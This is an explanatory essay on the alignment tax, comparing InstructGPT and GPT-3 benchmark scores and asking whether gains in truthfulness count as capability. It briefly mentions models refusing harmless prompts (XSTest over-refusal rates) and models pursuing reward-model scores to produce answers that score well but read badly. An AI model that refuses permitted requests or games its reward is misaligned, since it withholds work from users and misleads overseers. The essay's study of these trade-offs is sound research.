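# Whether gains in truthfulness, harmlessness and usability count as capability when the cost of alignment is measured

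## What the alignment tax measures and where the classification problem arises

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. Roughly speaking, a system is aligned when it does what people want and avoids doing harm. Aligning a system takes work and can make it worse at some tasks. The larger the tax, the more reason developers have to skip alignment. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developer time, extra computing or lost performance as well as money. Most technical papers now use the term only for lost performance.

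### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. It learns a great deal about the world, but nothing in this training makes it helpful. If given a question, it may answer it or write five similar questions, since both are plausible continuations.

Developers therefore train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, which is called fine-tuning. They usually begin with demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers). They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what people will like, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods leave out the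 reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why alignment can reduce performance in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Each round of training changes the same internal parameters that hold what the model learned earlier, so an adjustment that makes the model safer can also weaken an older skill. They do not think this explains every loss, and they list badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks as other possible causes. *Safety Tax* (2025) found such losses in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning training made the models better at reasoning but less safe. Safety training afterwards restored their safety but removed some of their reasoning ability.

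### Helpful, honest and harmless

Measuring the alignment tax requires a definition of alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, a working definition that many later papers have adopted.

A *helpful* assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details it needs and ideally redirects a misguided request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language.

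An *honest* assistant gives accurate information, and its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it claims to be 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge, rather than just imitating the manner of a humble expert.

A *harmless* assistant is not offensive or discriminatory. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, ideally even when the user disguises the request. It also takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

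Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria are partly subjective and can conflict, most clearly when a user wants help harming someone else. In an appendix, they define alignment more abstractly as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. Under this definition, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are practical signs of that overlap.

Two of the definition's three criteria partly describe a competent system, which complicates any attempt to set alignment against performance. Doing a task efficiently takes skill, and giving accurate information takes knowledge. The tests in the same paper have this problem too. The researchers wrote about fifty comparisons for each criterion, plus a set labelled "other", and each comparison required the model to choose the better of two responses. They say they made no effort to separate alignment from capabilities, and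 larger models did somewhat better even without any prompting towards alignment. They add in a footnote that the honesty items are probably the most correlated with capability, because they mix accuracy with things like a preference for expressions of humility, and take no account of how much the model knows.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term, and it first concerned development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that a responsible project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cut every corner but had the same ideas and similar computing power. His case rested largely on analogies with engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper if it did not matter whether they exploded, and NASA has produced almost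 bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent or intelligent. The tax was the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

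Christiano's overview slide for the talk, posted as *AI alignment landscape*, divides the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI. In a newsletter summary, *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, Shah (2019) pointed out that the tax applies only to alignment, not competence. This distinction is harder to apply to a trained model whose answers have become more accurate, because somebody first has to decide whether the improvement counts as alignment or competence.

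### Three taxes, one of them disputed

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, separated three costs of alignment in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. *Performance taxes* are losses in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. *Development taxes* are the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained with RLHF, cost about 5–20% as much to develop as its base model, GPT-3. *Time-to-deployment taxes* are the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. Collecting data, training and evaluating took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike reported that OpenAI could later produce a pretty good model in three.

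Money spent and time lost to delay are costs whatever they achieve, though how much of the spending to attribute to alignment is debatable, since the same training also makes the product easier to sell. Training can raise performance as well as lower it, however, and some of the gains are what the developer was paying for. The dispute over classification is therefore about the performance tax.

Leike's definition of that tax is short. If the unaligned model has performance Z on some capability X, and the aligned model has a lower performance Z′ on it, there is a performance tax on X:

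tax on X = Z − Z′

When Z′ is higher than Z, the aligned model has a negative tax, or alignment bonus. The formula is still in use. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the safety-trained model's score on the same set.

A difference in benchmark points is hard to turn into money, so Leike proposed a second measure. Suppose the aligned model can get from Z′ back to Z by using more computing power when it answers. If it needs T% more, the alignment tax is T%. One way to spend the extra computing is "best-of-n", where the model writes n answers and a selection step keeps the best. Leike worked two examples:

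- If the model always needs best-of-2, it does two runs where one used to be enough. That is a tax of 100%.
- If the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got a tax of 40%.

The second figure is wrong, as a commenter on the essay noted. The model still does one run on the other 90% of tasks, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, and the tax is 30%. Leike counted all four runs as extra, although the model would have done one of them anyway. In general, using best-of-n on a share p of tasks adds p × (n − 1) times the original compute, which is 100% in the first example and 30% in the second.

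Converting lost performance into extra computing works only if more attempts can restore the performance. If a model has lost a piece of knowledge altogether, or declines a certain kind of request every time, a hundred attempts may do no better than one, and the tax measured in computing then has no finite value.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a related conversion, but for training rather than answering. It expresses the capability lost as the equivalent amount of training compute. It measures the loss at a fixed level of safety, a sensible precaution because otherwise a recipe could appear to lose less capability simply by aligning the model less.

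### Both measures need a choice of X

Researchers must choose X before they can calculate either the difference in scores or the conversion into computing, and that choice alone can change the sign of the answer. Askell and colleagues tested a very light form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with the prompt, while smaller ones did significantly worse. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax at every size. So for the largest model, the prompt produced a bonus if X is coding and a tax if X is Lambada.

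Recent papers choose X differently. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), X is reasoning alone, meaning correctness on harmless problems such as those in mathematics, coding and logic. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures usefulness on harmless requests, partly by how often a model refuses prompts from XSTest, a collection that includes innocent questions phrased like dangerous ones. Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 15% of the English prompts, against 1% for an unaligned version. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 7%, against 8% for its unaligned version. By this measure, safety greatly reduces Gemma's usefulness but not Llama's, a difference that a test of mathematical reasoning could miss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies of the alignment tax measure distinct aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety, preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss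 is unavoidable.

Some definitions assume that alignment reduces capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which rules out a performance gain by definition. *SAVeR$^2$* is less strict, but it counts a gain in reasoning as zero tax, so the gain can never offset a loss elsewhere.

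The hardest improvements to classify are those that count as alignment under one definition and capability under another. Sun and colleagues assign four of their ten tests to safety and combine the other six into a general capability score. Those six include factual question-answering, under the heading "Truthful", and a test named HHH, for helpful, honest and harmless, under the heading "Helpful". Yet the paper's introduction uses the same three words to summarize what safety and reliability require. A model that became more truthful would therefore have a lower alignment tax by this paper's measure. Under Askell and colleagues' definition, it would have become better aligned, and the tax was supposed to measure what is given up to achieve that.

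Suppose a developer trains a base model to be a good assistant, and its translation score falls from 60 to 58 while its truthfulness score rises from 40 to 60. Measuring the alignment tax means separating capability, which the training may reduce, from the good behaviour it produces. Translation is clearly a capability. Truthfulness could be counted on either side, so the measured tax depends on how it is classified. Counting it on both sides would count the same gain twice.

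| Where truthfulness is entered | Alignment tax, in points | Alignment obtained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment side | 2 | 20 |
| Capability side | −18 (a bonus) | 0 |
| Both sides (double counting) | −18 (a bonus) | 20 |

If truthfulness counts as alignment, the alignment tax is modest and the improvement in behaviour is large. If it counts as capability, the tax is lower, but the account shows no gain in alignment. The third row looks best, but it is wrong because it includes the same twenty points on both sides.

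The twenty points can be divided between capability and alignment, since some may come from the model knowing more and others from its no longer repeating popular falsehoods it could already recognise. If k of the points count as capability, the tax is 2 − k and the alignment obtained is 20 − k. The tax disappears at k = 2, so reclassifying a tenth of the gain in truthfulness is enough to change the conclusion from "alignment is costly" to "alignment is free".

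This calculation gives a point of translation the same weight as a point of truthfulness, but a translation agency would give translation more. If a point of translation is worth w points of truthfulness, the tax becomes 2w − k. When w is above 10, the tax is positive even if all twenty points count as capability. When w is below 10, the sign depends on k, and finding k means deciding, for each kind of improvement, whether the model became able to do something new or became more inclined to do what it already could.

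## One training run under different bookkeeping rules

OpenAI published enough test scores for InstructGPT and its base model, GPT-3, to repeat this calculation with real numbers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports both models' scores on ordinary language tasks and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. RLHF lowered some scores and raised others, with TruthfulQA rising by far the most. The model's average score can therefore rise or fall depending on whether it includes TruthfulQA.

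### PPO and PPO-ptx

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in the usual RLHF steps, with about 40 contractors writing the demonstrations and ranking the model's answers. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the reinforcement learning, and they also call the resulting models PPO.

A reward model only approximates what people like, so a model that pursues its scores too hard can produce answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training maximises

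reward(x, y) − β × log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here p is the probability the model now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability the fine-tuned model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the answer is now ten times as likely as it was under the fine-tuned model, the penalty is β × log 10.

Even with this penalty, the PPO models lost ground on several language tests. The researchers' remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original kind of training text back in. While the model learns from the reward, it also keeps practising prediction on this text, which adds another term to the sum:

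γ × log p(text)

For plain PPO, γ is zero. The researchers call the version with the extra term PPO-ptx, and this is the model they normally mean by InstructGPT.

The simpler remedy of increasing the penalty did not work. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising β to 100 times its default value significantly reduced the reward, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, did not fully recover. Mixing in pretraining text restored both scores at that size with little loss of reward.

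The mixing also doubled the training time, so in Leike's terms, OpenAI exchanged part of a performance tax for a development tax. The development tax was small, since training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

### Which scores Ouyang and colleagues count

Ouyang and colleagues adopt the idea that an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless, and they sort their public tests into two kinds. Tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias measure safety, while tests of question answering, reading comprehension and summarisation measure performance on traditional language tasks. They use "alignment tax" only for losses on the language tasks. OpenAI's public announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), makes the same division. It lists TruthfulQA beside a toxicity test as a measure of safety and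 describes the tax as worse performance on academic language tasks.

The researchers wanted to measure honesty, which requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. They had no way to read GPT-3's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true, and they acknowledge that this captures only a small part of what truthfulness means.

The paper's appendix lists the scores for bias, toxicity, truthfulness and language tasks in one table without separating them, so anyone calculating an alignment tax from it has to decide again which scores count as capability. The scores below come from that table and are for the models with 175 billion parameters. "Zero-shot" prompts contained no worked examples, and "few-shot" prompts contained some. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

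| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | PPO, few-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
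| SST (whether a film review is positive) | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on a passage) | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions a passage may not answer) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
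| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The TruthfulQA row gives the share of answers that were both true and informative, so declining to answer does not raise a model's score. The prompt for this test always contained six example questions with answers, so the same scores appear on both sides of the table.

Plain PPO lost many points on reading and translation, including 20.6 on zero-shot SQuADv2. PPO-ptx recovered most of these losses. Its largest remaining gap was on DROP, where it trailed GPT-3 by 12.3 points zero-shot but only 1.9 points few-shot.

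Ouyang and colleagues do not average the tests. Averaging their unrounded scores gives the following changes from GPT-3. A minus sign means a loss, and therefore a tax.

| Average change, in points | PPO, zero-shot | PPO, few-shot | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language tests | −6.4 | −7.0 | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| Eight language tests and TruthfulQA | −0.1 | −0.6 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
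| Language tests without RTE | −9.3 | −9.4 | −2.9 | −0.3 |

Counting TruthfulQA as capability almost cancels plain PPO's large alignment tax. The other eight zero-shot changes add up to a loss of 51.1 points, and the gain on TruthfulQA is 50.1. For PPO-ptx without examples in the prompt, counting TruthfulQA turns a tax of 1.2 points into a bonus of 3.8, even though the model, training and scores are the same. With examples, PPO-ptx already has a bonus without TruthfulQA, so counting it changes only the size of the bonus.

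### How much weight the averages can bear

The average combines scores from different metrics. HellaSwag, WSC, RTE and SST are scored by the percentage of correct answers. QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit when the model's words overlap with the reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. A point of BLEU is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. One way around this is to express each change as a percentage of GPT-3's score. PPO-ptx then loses 5.6% on average across the eight zero-shot tests, mostly because its DROP score falls by 45%. Including TruthfulQA still turns this loss into a gain, of 14.4%.

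Some of the tests are also small. RTE has 277 questions, so its few-shot gain of 15.1 points amounts to about 42 questions. Without RTE, the few-shot bonus of PPO-ptx becomes a tax of 0.3 points. WSC has only 104 questions, so its one-point loss is a single question.

These calculations leave out two rows of the appendix table, which give scores for summarising news articles and Reddit posts. The scores in the two rows are identical for every model, which is hardly possible for two different collections of text, so they look like a printing error. Including the duplicated row once would reduce the zero-shot tax of PPO-ptx from 1.2 points to 0.8.

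The TruthfulQA score needs the most caution because the verdict on PPO-ptx depends on how that test's prompt is worded, as well as on whether the test counts as capability. PPO-ptx lost 9.9 points in total on the eight zero-shot tests, so it has to gain more than that on TruthfulQA to turn the average tax into a gain. It gained 43.8 points with the plain question-and-answer prompt, which contains examples, and 26.8 when the researchers replaced the examples with an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. With both the examples and the instruction, it gained only 7.3, which would leave an average tax of 0.3 points over the nine tests.

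These scores also come from an automatic judge, a set of models trained to recognise true and informative answers. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. The paper's main text relies instead on human raters, who found small but significant improvements. The researchers describe these as true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, whereas the automatic score rose to almost three times GPT-3's. If the automatic score had only doubled from GPT-3's 25.1, the average for PPO-ptx would still be positive, at +1.7, but plain PPO would show a tax of 2.9 points.

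### A bonus without reclassification

A negative tax does not always come from counting a safety score as capability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) averaged seven tests that are not ordinarily considered safety tests, covering exam questions from many subjects, school science, common sense, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. Without examples in the prompt, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF than before it. With examples, they did equally well. TruthfulQA scores also improved in the large models, but the researchers reported them separately, so they did not contribute to the measured gain in capability.

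Smaller models suffered losses that Bai and colleagues call severe taxes, and even the large models did not improve on trivia. The researchers suggest that collecting human feedback from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models may have favoured models of that size. They also presented multiple-choice questions with the options listed, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. In a separate experiment on writing Python code, RLHF improved the large models modestly, but giving the original coding model a good prompt worked slightly better.

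Size has a different effect in OpenAI's results, where PPO-ptx's average bonus over the eight zero-shot language tests falls from 3.1 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.4 at 6 billion, and becomes the tax of 1.2 points at 175 billion. The bonus in the small models comes mostly from SST, where the base models scored around 60% on a choice between two options and the trained ones scored 81% and 90%. The two studies share only one language test, HellaSwag, on which PPO-ptx also beat GPT-3. OpenAI's largest losses were on reading passages and translation, neither of which Bai and colleagues tested. The apparent disagreement about RLHF may partly be another case of two laboratories choosing a different X.

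Later studies, several of which Young (2026) reviews in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, have found small taxes more often than bonuses. One 2026 method restricts safety training to changes that should not affect general abilities. Models trained this way lose less than 1% on most benchmarks, but up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Safety training also harms reasoning more than other abilities. The bonus that Bai and colleagues found is therefore specific to particular models and tests. It still shows that an aligned model can beat its base model on capability tests, even when truthfulness, harmlessness and usability don't count as capability.

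The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on this paper and argues that RLHF is an early example of a technique that improves alignment and capability together. A commenter objected that applying the term "negative tax" to a whole technique stretches the meaning of both words. In the commenter's view, RLHF merely has two uses, and someone who trained only for helpfulness would lose nothing by leaving out harmlessness. The authors replied that some techniques improve both by their nature, and that laboratories with little interest in alignment use RLHF because it makes their models better. Wide adoption is good evidence that RLHF is useful, but weaker evidence that its alignment tax is negative, because a company may want the helpfulness and merely tolerate the rest.

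### Entering one gain twice

PPO-ptx improved performance on both HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and a researcher can correctly count the HellaSwag gain as capability and the TruthfulQA gain as alignment. The mistake is to count the TruthfulQA gain twice, first as evidence that the model is better aligned and then as evidence that aligning it sacrificed little capability.

Regulators have a rule for this. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes guidelines for weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, and EPA (2024) allows analysts to record a benefit as a negative cost, so that similar effects stay together, as long as the net benefit does not change. Another chapter, EPA (2021), warns against overlapping categories and double counting. The arithmetic behind the rule is simple. If B is the benefit, C is the cost, and an analyst moves a gain g from one side to the other, then

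(B − g) − (C − g) = B − C

Tested without examples, PPO-ptx lost 9.9 points in total on the language tests and gained 43.8 on TruthfulQA. If truthfulness counts as alignment, the cost is 9.9, the benefit is 43.8 and the net benefit is 33.9. If it counts as capability, the gain is subtracted from the losses, so the cost is −33.9, the alignment benefit from truthfulness is zero and the net benefit is still 33.9. Counting the gain on both sides raises the net benefit to 77.7, although the model is the same.

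The check works only if somebody calculates the net benefit, and papers on the alignment tax usually report only the tax. A reader cannot tell from a tax of −3.8 alone whether the developer improved alignment without losing capability or counted the main alignment benefit as capability.

Young's theory shows what double counting does to a more formal account. Young argues that researchers had used the tax informally, as a difference between benchmark scores, without giving it a mathematical definition. The theory treats safety and capability as two directions in the space of a model's internal activity, separated by an angle α. Training can shift the model by at most a distance B. The largest possible safety gain S for a given change in capability C is then

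S = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle α is 60 degrees. With capability held constant, safety can rise by at most 0.87. If capability rises by 0.5, safety can rise by 1, so the two improvements support each other. Young calls this a negative tax. At 120 degrees the numbers are the same, except that capability has to fall by 0.5 for safety to rise by 1. Young's "tax rate", the square of cos α, is 0.25 in both cases, so it measures how closely safety and capability are linked but not whether the link produces a tax or a bonus.

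When the angle is zero, the formula becomes S = C. A positive C means a gain in capability, so the formula implies that every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability, although Young describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. If a researcher uses truthfulness to define both directions, the angle is zero by construction, and safety and capability will appear to improve by equal amounts. That bonus follows from the definitions, so it gives no information about the training. Bai and colleagues' bonus is informative because their capability tests are separate from their measures of good behaviour.

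A serious reply to the charge of double counting is that one improvement can benefit two parties. TruthfulQA includes the question of whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A true answer benefits the customer who asked, and therefore the company that sells the assistant. It also benefits the people to whom the customer would otherwise have passed on the myth. Economists would count both benefits. EPA (2024) treats this as the question of standing, meaning whose gains and losses belong in the analysis, and notes that the most inclusive answer is everyone the policy affects.

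The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, written in response to the OpenAI and Anthropic papers, similarly suggests that safety is to some degree a capability, since a completely unsafe system is also useless. It compares this with early cars, which engineers had to make less dangerous before they could be of much use. The post also gives a sceptical reading, in which RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning and the idea of an alignment tax does not apply to these models at all. On that reading, almost nothing counts as alignment, and the gain in truthfulness is ordinary product improvement.

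The reply about two parties is right in principle, but it requires two valuations. If the gain in truthfulness is worth a to the company and b to everyone else, the total benefit is a + b, and the company can subtract a from what alignment costs it. A score of 43.8 points measures the behaviour that produces both benefits, and adding it to itself assumes that they are equal without estimating either. Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving TruthfulQA out of their alignment tax figures. Sun and colleagues, who include factual question-answering in their capability score, would run into it if they also presented the same gain as an improvement in safety.

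## What "capability" can mean

Whether InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA counts as a gain in capability depends on what "capability" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. The definition matters most for models that do less than they could. One model might repeat a popular myth but answer correctly when the question is worded differently. Another might refuse a lawful request, such as one for help killing a frozen program. A third might solve a certain kind of problem only after careful prompting. Further training could fix each of these faults, but it is unclear whether the fixed model would be more capable or only better behaved.

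### What a model would achieve if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most careful definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, a model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions that call for X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X. These conditions include the prompt and the settings that govern how the model picks each word.

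The word "reliably" in this definition rules out luck, since a program that chose words at random would occasionally produce the right answer to anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) quantifies this requirement. For a fixed computing budget, let P(q) be the chance that the model solves problem q. The model has a reliable capability if P(q) reaches some threshold δ, and the problem is out of reach if P(q) is practically zero. Problems in between are the frontier of what the model is learning. The budget matters as much as the threshold, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Harding and Sharadin add that the right threshold depends on the capability, since even one success at producing hate speech may be worrying.

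The phrase "some background conditions" separates competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another.

The condition about aiming at X rules out coincidences. If Kevin had memorised which of the test vases were forgeries, he would get a perfect score without being able to detect a forgery. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. To detect this, an evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then reword the question, which should not. The evaluator does not count outputs that fail this check as attempts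 and calculates the success rate on the rest.

Harding and Sharadin think RLHF leaves most of a model's abilities alone and mainly changes how often the model tries to use them. They point out that RLHF alters a model far less than its earlier training did, that a little further training easily undoes it, and that the right prompt can bypass it.

They also argue that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions where it does best. In the InstructGPT results, both GPT-3 and PPO-ptx scored higher on all eight language tests when the prompt included worked examples, so those scores come closer to measuring ability. By that measure, PPO-ptx has a small average bonus instead of a small tax. But testing two kinds of prompt is far from a full search for the best conditions, and a better prompt might favour either model.

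The definition works less well for perfect refusals. Suppose training ensured that no prompt could ever make a model write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers have noticed the same problem with people, such as someone who could dance if she tried, except that trying makes her so nervous that she flails. Harding and Sharadin suggest the definition could be amended to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to X. A model that could not be brought to attempt X under any conditions would then lack the ability.

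### What makes a system valuable

In debates about AI safety, some people use "capability" to mean anything that makes an AI system more useful or desirable to a person or company. Under this definition, alignment is part of capability, because people want assistants that do what they ask.

The best argument for this usage is that the alignment tax is supposed to explain why developers might skip alignment, and a developer making that choice cares about the value of the finished product. Customers pay for accurate answers as readily as for good translations. One participant in the 2026 LessWrong discussion *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* accordingly counts work on "graders", models that score another model's answers during training, as ordinary capabilities work. This work makes it harder for the trained model to get high scores by cheating, which improves its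 behavior, but developers also have commercial reasons to do it.

Two earlier claims resemble this definition but don't amount to it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Bai and colleagues' remark that "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". In context, they meant that large models can learn good behaviour alongside skills such as coding, without one damaging the other. The 2022 claim that safety is to some degree a capability rested on a comparison with early cars, but that comparison also covers a later stage, when cars no longer explode and further safety measures make driving less pleasant. Seat belts were very unpopular when governments first required them. Safety adds to usefulness only while a lack of it prevents people from using the product.

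If alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, better chips improve alignment as well as capability. More computing power was a main reason GPT-4 gave users what they wanted more often than GPT-3 did. Similarly, a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and closer to what its programmers intended. This counts against a common reply to the usefulness definition, which is that alignment would be a very small part of capability because faster chips and better training software make AI more useful without aligning it.

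Usefulness can also exist without alignment. A highly competent AI agent with no concern for people could be very profitable as long as its owners could control it. Training that gave it such concern might not raise its commercial value, in which case the usefulness definition would not count the most important improvement as a gain.

*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) instead treats competence as part of alignment. It criticises developers for aligning models to one general set of values for every situation. In its framework, alignment can teach a model knowledge, skills or behaviours. A mental health assistant might need to offer individual strategies in the United States and family-centred ones in China. An assistant that was kind but knew nothing about mental health would be unsuitable in either country.

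The division is practical because each kind of competence needs different training. Varshney and colleagues recommend questions and answers for knowledge, repeated examples for skills, and people's preferences for behaviours. But if a developer trains a translation assistant, this framework counts better translation as an alignment gain. Only losses in capabilities outside the assistant's intended purpose would then count towards the alignment tax, so the measured tax would be small almost by definition. Varshney and colleagues call alignment an "empty signifier", a term that different people fill with different goals. Combining their usage with the usefulness definition of capability would count nearly every improvement as both an alignment gain and a capability gain.

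### Power and direction

Other writers separate how powerful a system is from what it is trying to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys someone apples, mistakenly thinking they prefer them to oranges, is still aligned. Learning the preference makes the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. An aligned assistant may also build an unaligned AI by accident. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment".

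In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a writer using the name Roko draws a related distinction. "Aimability" means that an AI does what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Roko compares the two to a car's engine and its navigation system, which different engineers can design largely independently. Respondents to Roko's informal polls split roughly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant.

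A more abstract version of the same idea measures a system's capability by the difficulty of the outcomes it can bring about, and its alignment by how desirable those outcomes are compared with others of equal difficulty. For example, solving a hard chemistry problem takes the same skill whether the product is a medicine or a poison.

Separating power from direction is useful mainly because it isolates a problem that more skill cannot solve. A system working against people becomes more dangerous as its knowledge increases, so adding its knowledge to its good behaviour would give a misleading total.

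The difficulty is deciding what a model is trying to do. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, and that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. Knowing the goal used in training is not enough to decide this. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise it.

Critics also ask how to distinguish a mistake about a person's wishes from a different goal. A system that infers its user's wishes from their behaviour might make a bad assumption and get those wishes entirely wrong. It may still be trying to help in Christiano's sense, although it acts like a system with some other goal. Correcting the assumption would then count as a gain in competence, and so reduce the measured alignment tax. Others object that separating alignment from competence leaves urgent problems, such as helping people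 understand their own values, outside alignment.

Aim and power may also be harder to separate in a real machine than in Roko's car. An AI could be a collection of habits with no distinct goal. Training it to pursue any one aim consistently would make it more effective, and so more powerful.

### Scores on a fixed list

Most studies define capability by a list of benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues used their traditional language tests, and Sun and colleagues used the average of six tests. An advantage of this approach is that other researchers can repeat the measurement. As Harding and Sharadin note, a shared set of questions and a shared scoring rule let researchers measure small improvements without worrying that the test has changed. Publishing the list before training also prevents researchers from reclassifying a gain as capability or alignment after seeing the results.

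A benchmark score is still only evidence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities have no benchmark, and that some, such as writing beautiful poetry or making new scientific discoveries, may never have a good one. A model can also score well for reasons other than having the capability being tested. They cite a 2023 study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect questions, so its score was weak evidence of its ability to reason about causes.

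*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes between a criterion, such as fluency or correctness, and the metric that turns it into a number. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer judge whether the metric is suitable. The paper also recommends recording the test conditions, including the settings, available tools and computing budget. Without these details, a reader could not interpret PPO-ptx's performance loss on DROP, which was large without examples in the prompt and small with them.

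*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) replaces the benchmark with smaller units called capability slices, which are groups of test questions that share similar conditions. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over one or more slices. One failed question proves little, because the wording may be ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the answer. This definition suggests measuring the alignment tax by comparing the aligned and unaligned models slice by slice, because an average can stay the same while the model gets better at one kind of question and worse at another.

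### Separate scales for ability and tendency

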